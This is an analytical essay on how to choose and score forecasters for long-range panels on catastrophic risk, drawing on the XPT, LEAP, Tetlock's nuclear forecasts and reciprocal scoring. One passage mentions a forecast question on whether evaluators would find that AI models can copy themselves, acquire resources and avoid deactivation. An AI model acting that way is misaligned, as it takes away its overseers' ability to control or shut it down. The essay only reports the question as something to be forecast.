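Nobody has reported asking busy experts to take the test. Time is probably not the main obstacle, since 147 experts completed FRI's eight-hour economic survey. LEAP's experts earned roughly $227 an hour, so testing all 339 of them would cost about $77,000 for an hour-long test and about $22,000 for the 17-minute version. Embarrassment may be a bigger obstacle, because a professor who is happy to give an opinion on AI may not want a score for basic reasoning on file. Since 93% of the experts LEAP invited already don't take part, a compulsory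 test could drive away people the panel badly needs. An optional test after enrolment, with private results, seems safer, although those who expect to do badly would be the most likely to skip it.

The denominator neglect test suits panels of the general public much better. FRI's public sample gave far lower estimates of extinction risk after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Giving them the test beforehand, which takes two or three minutes, would have let FRI check whether people who handle proportions well changed their answers less.

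## Does accuracy on short questions carry over to long ones?

A track record or a test score helps an organiser choose a long-horizon panel only if people who forecast the next year or two well also forecast the next fifty years well. The XPT allows a partial check because its participants answered both kinds of question in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in a report that September.

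### The XPT's first 38 results

The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), summarises the scores. FRI compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields, and both with a sample of educated members of the public. It also scored two mechanical rules on the same questions, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI gives the differences in standard deviations, each about the distance between the median participant and someone at the 84th percentile.

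Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a random member of the better group would beat a random member of the worse one about 55% of the time. Karger and his colleagues had guessed before the tournament that generalists would out-predict specialists, but they didn't on these questions.

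The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around the panel's 3rd percentile. So the XPT recruited people who forecast better than the educated public, either because they were more skilled or because they worked harder. But the scores give an organiser no reason to prefer superforecasters to experts or the other way round.

Individual participants still failed to beat either of the mechanical rules. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is a very good forecast for these over three years, but the same rule would always put the chance of human extinction at zero, so it would be no use on a panel about 2100. Because a forecaster can do well on such questions mainly by predicting little change, they are a weak test of the judgement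 needed for long-run questions.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy over individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. Over these three years, combining many people's forecasts therefore mattered far more than choosing which group to ask. But a median can only cancel errors that differ from person to person, and on AI nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

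### AI and climate

Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks. Three covered MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

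| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts were clearly closer, though their average of 24.6% was still low. All four questions depended on how quickly language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss on all of them. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If they amount to one question, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1.

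The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

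In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate on hydrogen, which didn't. The AI and climate experts hardly overlapped, but specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field. If so, the AI experts were more accurate partly because their field happened to advance quickly. The XPT's groups also disagreed less about how capable AI would become than about how much harm it would do, so benchmark results are only indirect evidence about the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction.

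Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews forecasts for a single year. The median was about right on two benchmarks, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close on two others, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Some of the people who explained their Cybench forecasts had expected the benchmark to be hard instead of extending the existing trend. The XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT, and had to predict up to three years ahead.

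### Did the accurate forecasters worry more or less?

FRI then sorted participants into quarters by their short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So keeping only the participants who went on to score well would not have moved the median risk estimates in any consistent direction.

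FRI has only estimates for 2100, so it can't yet test whether short-run accuracy carries over to the long run. It could carry over even if it is unrelated to the size of those estimates. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 1%. Three people with excellent short-run scores put it at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and three with poor scores put it at 0.05%, 1% and 20%. Both groups have a median of 1%, so short-run accuracy seems unrelated to the risk estimate. Yet the first group's estimates are far closer to the truth overall, so its accuracy has carried over.

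A clear correlation would also have been hard to interpret. People who give low probabilities to everything score well when little changes, and they also give low estimates of extinction, whether or not those estimates are right. On the AI questions, people who expected rapid progress had the advantage, and they may also worry more about AI. These tendencies could partly cancel out in an overall score.

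The correlations may also be near zero because people who disagree about 2100 don't disagree much about the next few years. FRI later looked for such early disagreement in a project with 22 people. Those worried about AI put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups forecast questions that would resolve by 2030 and explained how each outcome would change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best of these questions was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

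One question was whether an independent body such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. A "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave a "yes" only about a 1% chance, so they expected their opinion to be much the same in 2030.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group gave 40%. If both sides are right about what would change their minds, even perfect scoring of their forecasts up to 2030 would leave most of their disagreement about 2100 unresolved.

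A few people with high estimates of catastrophe have done well on short questions. The AI Futures Project is a research group whose staff tend to expect very powerful AI soon. Three of them placed 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 people who forecast AI progress in 2025, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These are strong results, but the list includes only staff who agreed to be named with their forecasts. Each of the three also had their worst result on a benchmark where they overestimated progress. The results suggest that people with short timelines can forecast benchmarks well, but they give little reason to adopt those people's estimates of catastrophe.

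### How a real link can disappear

Even a strong link between short-run skill and long-run forecasts might not have shown up in the XPT. Its participants had passed some kind of screen, so they probably differed less in skill than people in general. This range restriction would weaken any correlation with skill, just as the narrow spread of citations among LEAP's computer scientists would weaken a correlation with citations.

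Let *r* be the correlation in a broad population between short-run skill and something else, such as long-run accuracy or an estimate of risk. Let *u* be the spread of skill on the panel divided by its spread in the population. The correlation on the panel is then

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

To see why, measure long-run accuracy in units where its variance in the population is 1. Skill accounts for *r*² of that variance and everything else for 1 − *r*². On the panel, the part due to skill shrinks to *r*²*u*², while the rest stays the same. The correlation is the standard deviation due to skill, *ru*, divided by the new total standard deviation. (This assumes that selection changes only the spread of skill, not how skill relates to long-run accuracy.)

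With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.4,

*r*′ = 0.2 / √0.79 ≈ 0.23.

Skill explains 25% of the variance in the population but only about 5% on the panel.

Luck weakens the correlation further, because FRI observed people's scores and not their skill. The 38 questions overlapped in subject, and participants had to answer only a random selection of the shorter-run ones. Suppose that the results carry as much information as 19 independent questions. If skill and luck matter equally over 100 questions, as in the earlier model of tournament winners, skill accounts for 19/119, or 16%, of the variance in scores. A noisy score's correlation with anything else is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of that share:

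0.23 × √0.16 ≈ 0.09.

With 169 participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a correlation of 0.5 in the wider population could easily go undetected on the XPT panel.

The gap between the panel and the public suggests that 0.4 isn't an extreme value for *u*. In a population made up half of people like the panellists and half of people like the public sample, the two groups' averages would be 1.82 standard deviations apart. Each would be 0.91 from the middle, which adds 0.91² ≈ 0.83 to the variance in skill. If the variance within each half is 0.16, as it is on the panel in the example above, the total is 0.99 and *u* = √(0.16/0.99) ≈ 0.40. A different mix of people would give a different value, and the public's scores may vary more than the panel's.

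The XPT could therefore have missed the link, but none of this is evidence that the link exists. An organiser choosing among people who would all pass the initial screen has to work with the weaker correlation, whatever its cause. Suppose the organiser keeps the half of the panel with the better short-run scores. Their scores are on average 0.80 standard deviations above the panel's mean, so with a correlation of 0.09 their expected advantage in long-run accuracy is 0.80 × 0.09 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations. That is far smaller than the gain of about one standard deviation that the XPT got from taking medians on short questions, and the organiser would have to drop half the panel to achieve it.

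### Scoring old forecasts

Instead of waiting for new long-range forecasts to resolve, researchers can score forecasts that people made decades ago. Muehlhauser looked for such forecasts and found many that were vague or had no stated probability. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the version of his review on Open Philanthropy's website, gives further reasons why we can learn so little from them.

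The old forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. He asked the team behind one of the more transparent reviews of old forecasts to do a new study of long-range ones. The team treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a given year, which led to some odd verdicts, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

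The most serious problem for an organiser choosing people is that hardly any of these studies can show why some forecasts did better than others. A group of forecasters that did well in 1970 may have had better members, a better method or easier questions. Researchers could have separated these explanations by assigning methods at random and giving everyone the same questions, but few did.

Muehlhauser finds some encouragement in an unpublished report from the Good Judgment Project. The report used a measure that shows, roughly, how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. He thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods. But the evidence covers only about one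 year, which is far short of ten years and even further short of 78.

He also checked the often-repeated claim that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study fell towards chance by five years out. Their accuracy did fall, but by less than he had first assumed. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts had not yet resolved at the time.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on long-range accuracy. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, they scored predictions that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997.

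Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, they estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, which required a declaration and at least one verifiable test explosion. They spent about a minute on each country. In 1997, participants also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes.

Tetlock and colleagues classed people as specialists if they had spent a good part of their career on the subject or, in 1997, had written about it. There were 15 nuclear specialists across the two years and nine border specialists. They compared each group with everyone else, mostly highly educated people who knew more about other subjects.

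The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. It includes the no-change rule and a rule that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that actually changed. The second rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Forecast | Specialists | Other forecasters | No change | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
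| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Nuclear specialists beat the other forecasters at every horizon. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years, compared with 52% from the others. For countries that didn't, they gave 9%, compared with 13%. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, roughly half of the specialists' 25-year advantage came from countries that became nuclear powers and half from those that didn't.

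Border specialists had no such advantage. They gave an average probability of 37% to border changes that happened within 25 years, slightly below everyone else's 41%. Accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helps more when a field has durable principles. The engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics of secession. If they're right, specialists might be more useful for predicting whether someone could build a dangerous pathogen than whether a government would stop them. Most questions about existential risk have both a technical and a political part.

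The mechanical rules also did worse here than in the XPT. The no-change rule was as accurate as the nuclear specialists at five years, but its error was more than twice theirs at 25 years. This makes sense because changes accumulate, so a forecaster with some idea of where they will occur has a growing advantage over a rule that always predicts no change. Short questions about slow-moving quantities may therefore fail to reveal knowledge that improves longer forecasts. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that gave forecasters a chance to beat the rule. They required between 5% and 25% of cases to change over 25 years, which excluded any subject where nothing changed and the no-change rule would have been perfect.

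The nuclear specialists were ahead at 5 years and still ahead at 25, but part of this apparent carry-over comes from overlap between the questions. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who had predicted that in 1997 got credit in the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year scores. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status over the whole period, yet the main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon as separate cases. It estimates the specialists' advantage at 0.40 standard deviations with a *p*-value below 0.001, and that *p*-value is surely too low.

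The researchers checked whether the result was a fluke by rescoring the forecasts under hypothetical outcomes. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon, the specialists' advantage would have risen slightly, to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired them too, everyone's scores would have been much worse, but the specialists would still have been ahead by 0.36. This is decent evidence that the specialists knew something about proliferation, but it doesn't show whether they would do equally well with a different set of countries in another period.

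The study also does not test selecting forecasters by their record on short-term questions. Its specialists qualified by career, not by earlier forecasts, and some may have been poor forecasters on other subjects. Participants could answer only in steps of 10%, and they answered zero 65% of the time, so their scores can't show whether anyone can distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

### The chance of nuclear war

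One question from 1997 is closer to the XPT's subject. It asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. These are the average answers.

| Horizon | Nuclear specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists scored better over the first 25 years because no nuclear war happened. This record gives an organiser little help in deciding whom to believe about 2097, since the two groups' estimates are almost the same by then. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who forecast better does nothing to narrow the uncertainty. Similarly, in the XPT, sorting people by accuracy left the long-run estimates unchanged.

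A single nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have changed the record greatly, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85, against 0.73 for the others. One run of history can't show whether the specialists were right about the risk, or whether the true risk was 5% a year and the world was lucky. Like Karger and colleagues, Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scores for catastrophes.

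A long-range forecast also calls for a skill that short questions barely test, which is working out how risk adds up. If the chance of an event is 10% every five years, and each period is independent, the chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher gave later forecasts below what this formula implies. They seem to have stayed too close to their first answer. The formula assumes a constant risk, and a forecaster may have good reasons to expect the risk to fall, so a low answer isn't always a mistake. But someone could be excellent at one-year questions and still be bad at extending a forecast to later dates. Nuclear specialists' forecasts were closest to the formula in the published chart, although expertise made no statistically significant difference in the analysis that combined both subjects.

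Averaging forecasts helped at every horizon, and most at 25 years. The researchers also tested a more sophisticated method meant to combine the different information people hold. It worked best at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25. The researchers suggest that specialised knowledge still separates forecasters over ten years, while by 25 years most of the difference between them is noise. With only 47 forecasters, this is only tentative evidence, but if it holds elsewhere, a long-horizon panel would gain more from extra members than from careful weighting by skill.

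Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them to longer horizons. If the curves hold, nuclear specialists would still do better at 100 years than someone who always answers 50%, while forecasts about borders would be no better than that at just over 50 years. Always answering 50% is a very low standard for rare events. If 12% of countries change status, always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, while always answering 12% gives about 0.11. The curves are also based on scores at three horizons, so I would not put much weight on their shape beyond 25 years.

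### Results still to come

The University of Waterloo's *The tournament* describes a newer project in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public made forecasts 1, 2 and 20 years ahead about public health, war and peace, the economy and climate change. Participants first answered in spring 2022 and repeated the exercise in 2023 and 2024. Unlike in the older studies, the same people forecast the same subjects at each horizon, so researchers will eventually be able to correlate their one-year scores with their 20-year scores.

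The researchers will have to wait until the 2040s to learn whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long ones. The forecasts from 2022 should give the cleanest test, because in later years participants learned how they had ranked. Someone who hears that they finished in the bottom 5% may change how they forecast, or lose interest. The researchers also measured intellectual humility, open-mindedness and willingness to revise beliefs, so they may be able to find out whether any of these predicts long-range accuracy better than a short-run score does.

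LEAP has begun to produce results sooner. Its fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

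The miss is striking, but it rests on little data. A commenter on FRI's post noted that the set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Earlier models had each solved at most one, though together they had solved three different problems. We can't tell from this result whether LEAP's experts forecast badly in general, or whether its better forecasters expect something different in 2040. Panellists disagreed a lot about the benchmark, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. FRI plans to find out who is most accurate on questions like this one and what those people think about other subjects.

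The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Some are about the economy, such as American spending on computer research, the share of US output from software and information services, and labour force participation in rich countries. Others are about global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. There are also questions about the first publicly known advanced AI, the use of nuclear weapons, and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups of forecasters expected about two such emergencies, so that question won't help anyone choose between them.

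One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). A "no" on the questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030 would do even less to distinguish the two groups.

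The 2030 results will let FRI test whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. Range restriction and luck will make any correlation look weaker than it is. Repeated subjects will have the opposite effect, because someone who doubted in 2022 that hydrogen would get cheap has already scored well on the 2024 price and may score well on the 2030 price for the same reason. A more informative test would be whether the people who did best on climate and weapons questions by 2025 also do best on AI questions in 2030.

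## Can forecasters be ranked on questions nobody can score?

An organiser filling a panel this year can't wait for the 2030 results and needs another way to rank people. One option is intersubjective accuracy, which measures how well a person predicts the forecasts of a chosen group. Another is Roger Cooke's classical model, which tests experts on seed questions from their own field and gives more weight to those who do well.

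### Paying people to predict a median they can't see

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains how the two-team method rewards careful forecasting when there will be no outcome to score against. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn bigger prizes. If the other team's members are skilled and trying hard to get the right answer, the best way to predict their median is to try just as hard to do the same.

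That reasoning depends on what people expect of each other. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once the others have settled on a number, nobody gains by giving a different one, so the lazy answers are as stable as the careful one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they can win only by matching her, which means doing the work too, so the method needs people with a reputation for diligence.

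Forecasters might also hold back something they know because they doubt the other group knows it. To address this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams work for facts that people can look up, but less well for arguments that everyone has read and most people reject, as with many arguments about AI risk. A forecaster who finds such an argument convincing should still leave it out when predicting the others' median.

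### What happens when everyone shares an error

The study includes a simple model of a forecaster's incentives. Let *θ* be the truth, *f* the person's forecast and *m* the average forecast of the others. The person wants to minimise

*α*(*f* − *θ*)² + *π*(*f* − *m*)²,

plus the cost of effort, where *α* is how much they care about the truth for its own sake and *π* is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average,

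*f* = (*α* × best guess of *θ* + *π* × best guess of *m*) / (*α* + *π*).

In the model, each forecaster receives a piece of evidence that is noisy but right on average. That evidence is the forecaster's best guess of both the truth and the others' forecasts, so the forecaster does best by reporting it honestly.

Suppose instead that the evidence is not right on average, and everyone's is too high or too low by the same amount, *b*. If nobody notices, both groups report what they see, their medians agree, and everyone receives a good prize for a forecast that is wrong by *b*. Someone who does notice does best by correcting only the fraction *α*/(*α* + *π*) of the error, which is a tenth if the prize matters nine times as much to them as the truth. A bigger prize encourages more effort, but it also makes a dissenter more likely to go along with the mistake.

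### The experiment with three conditions

Karger and colleagues tested the payment method on questions with real outcomes. On 4 and 5 June 2021, 1,479 people from the Prolific website forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, share prices and the weather. The researchers excluded 195 of them for reasons such as rushing or failing attention checks.

Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One group was told that the five most accurate people would win $100 each. Another was told that the prizes would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. The control group was told that five winners would be drawn at random. Another 17 superforecasters answered separately, with prizes for accuracy.

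| Condition | People | Median error score (lower is better) | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

(Zero is the control group's mean and one unit is its standard deviation. The medians are all negative because a few terrible forecasts pulled the mean up.)

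Reciprocal scoring did about as well as paying for accuracy, and both beat random prizes. But the published standard errors are large enough that reciprocal scoring could be worse than paying for accuracy by roughly 0.15, which would be most of the gain over random prizes.

Reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse on a secondary measure that used all five percentiles people gave for each quantity. That measure adds up the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, so it rewards people for giving five numbers that are close together. The worse result may partly reflect wider ranges rather than worse knowledge.

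The experiment shows that expecting a reciprocal score can get people to forecast carefully. It doesn't test whether the people with the best reciprocal scores are the most accurate, which an organiser needs to know before using those scores to screen forecasters. The questions also concerned outcomes less than four weeks away.

### Two teams agree about COVID-19

In August 2020, the same researchers had used the method on questions without knowable answers. They asked two separate teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, with everything else unchanged. The policies included a federal mask mandate, school closures and a $20 billion vaccine prize. Nobody can observe deaths under a policy the government didn't adopt, so each forecaster earned a bonus for coming close to the other team's median.

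The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to the teams' favourite single policy, a strict three-week stay-at-home order.

The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts could be checked. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000. About 379,000 people died that year, which was close to their 75th percentile. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, about a third of the nearly 317,000 deaths recorded by 29 September.

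The reciprocal bonus would not have exposed either miss, because a forecaster who expected 300,000 deaths in 2021 would have earned less by saying so. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The error for 2021 was much larger than that, so most of it probably reflected what forecasters believed.

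### Finding one person as wise as a crowd

Organisers can also compare people's ordinary forecasts with the crowd's, without asking for predictions about anyone else. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, treat the crowd's average as a stand-in for the outcome. Suppose a forecaster says 15% and the crowd says 25%. If the event happens, the forecaster's Brier score will be 0.7225, and if it doesn't, 0.0225. Weighting these by the crowd's probabilities gives an expected score of

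0.25 × 0.7225 + 0.75 × 0.0225 = 0.1975.

Someone who agreed with the crowd would have an expected score of 0.1875. The difference, 0.01, is the squared distance between the two forecasts, (0.25 − 0.15)². This holds for any yes-or-no question, so ranking people by this score on the same questions amounts to ranking them by distance from the crowd.

The researchers recruited 406 people online to forecast 12 quantities and events around the 2020 US election, such as the winner, the price of bitcoin and the number of new COVID-19 cases. There were five rounds, three weeks apart, and 175 people completed them all. The expected scores were a good guide to the real ones:

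- for individual forecasts, the correlation was 0.56;
- for people's average scores within a round, it was 0.63;
- for their averages over all five rounds, it was 0.66, so the expected scores accounted for about 44% of the variance in real accuracy.

The researchers then split 11 of the items into a set of five and a set of six, in all 462 possible ways. Expected scores on one set predicted accuracy on the other almost as well as real scores did. A single top scorer was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group of forecasters.

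The benefit came mainly from avoiding people who make large errors. The scores were better at separating poor forecasters from decent ones than decent ones from excellent ones, and choosing the top scorers didn't make a large crowd more accurate. Existential-risk panels have mostly excluded the worst forecasters already, so the method would probably help them less.

In the published version, *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) also asked people what they expected others to believe and found that the answers worked for evaluating them. In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024) likewise report a strong connection between predicting others' forecasts well and forecasting well. Their participants predicted the answers of both an average forecaster and a superforecaster.

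*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that chance in the outcomes adds noise to skill estimates based on them. Comparing forecasters with a crowd avoids this noise because the comparison doesn't depend on how events turn out. With only a dozen questions, a crowd score might even be a better guide to skill than a score based on outcomes.

All of this assumes that the crowd is roughly right. Researchers can check that it usually is on elections and share prices, but not on extinction by 2100. The XPT's crowd on that question consisted of two groups whose medians differed eightfold.

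### The XPT's best predictors gave lower risk estimates

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its questions about dates after 2030. Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

In a post written with FRI, Rose Hadshar compares the top fifth of predictors with everyone else. The table gives median estimates for AI by 2100.

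| Group | People | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best predictors among superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29 or 30 | 12% | 3% |
| Best predictors among AI experts | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

Keeping only the best predictors would cut the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction to about a twelfth of its original value, and the superforecasters' to less than a quarter. The gap between the groups would shrink from about eightfold to less than threefold. But the experts' new estimate of 0.24% is the median of five answers, so it is one person's answer and could easily have been quite different.

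The XPT article by Karger and colleagues reports the same pattern among people who were strongly worried about AI. They overestimated how much long-run risk other participants saw, and their own forecasts were especially extreme for distant dates but not for near ones.

The better forecasters may be less worried. Someone who misjudges what a hundred colleagues think, after months of reading their comments, may be misjudging other things too. Perhaps they mostly talk to people who agree with them. Hadshar says there is evidence linking reciprocal scores with short-range accuracy. If that link also holds for long-range questions, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

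But the pattern has simpler explanations. People often assume that others think as they do, which is enough to produce it. Suppose each participant predicts the superforecasters' median by taking the geometric mean of the true median, 0.38%, and their own estimate. Someone who believes 10% predicts 1.95%, which is 1.57 percentage points too high. Someone who believes 0.01% predicts 0.06%, which is only 0.32 points too low. The second prediction is slightly further off in proportion, but if the score squares the error in percentage points, as the 2021 experiment did, the first participant's penalty is about 24 times as large. Because a probability can't fall below zero, even an absurdly low belief incurs only a small penalty under such a score.

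Familiarity with the group also affects reciprocal scores. Hadshar notes that superforecasters got higher scores because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, which is to the superforecasters' credit. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may already know what the others think. The experts had no similar advantage in predicting each other, probably because they came from several fields and had little contact before the tournament.

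Short-run results could in principle help decide between these explanations. If high reciprocal scores came from general forecasting skill, and skill led people to lower estimates, the XPT's more accurate forecasters should also have given lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't find this, but the expected effect might be tiny. If reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.3 with short-run accuracy and −0.3 with risk estimates, the correlation between accuracy and risk estimates could be as weak as 0.3 × −0.3 = −0.09, about the size of the standard error for 169 people. The near-zero result is therefore some reason to doubt the skill explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

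A different reference group could produce a different ranking. If an organiser paid people to predict the median at a company whose staff were very worried about AI, worried participants would have the advantage. Karger and colleagues mention a variant that avoids choosing one group. A team studying China policy identified four schools of thought and argued that the best forecasters would be good at predicting what each school would say. An AI panel could do the same with worried and sceptical groups. The scores would measure how well each person understands both sides, which would help an organiser choose people to explain the disagreement but not decide which side is right.

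### When a prediction about the panel looks like a probability

Questions about other people's opinions can also confuse readers. An early LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. FRI's summary reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panellists.

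A forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate and still answer 23%, because panels seldom agree on anything. To recover a probability, we need to know how the panel would vote in each case. Suppose an expert thinks 90% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario if it happened, and 20% would choose it even if it didn't. An answer of 23% then implies a probability *p* such that

0.90*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.23,

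so *p* is about 4%. If the expert expected 40% to choose it in the first case and 10% in the second, the same answer would imply about 43%.

FRI sensibly asked the question this way because the scenarios combine many developments, only some of which may happen, and a panel vote gives FRI a definite answer to score. But a headline should report the average as the share of the panel that experts expect to choose the scenario.

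### Scoring experts on seed questions

Cooke's classical model weights experts using the real outcomes of seed questions, which are separate from the target questions. For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for the true value. The organiser calculates two scores from these answers and multiplies them to get the expert's weight.

The calibration score measures how well the true values fit those percentages. In the long run, 5% of true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the median, 45% between the median and the highest, and 5% above the highest. Call these shares *p*₁ to *p*₄ and the shares actually observed *s*₁ to *s*₄. The mismatch is

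*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*ND*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. It ranges from near 0 for a bad fit to near 1 for a good one.

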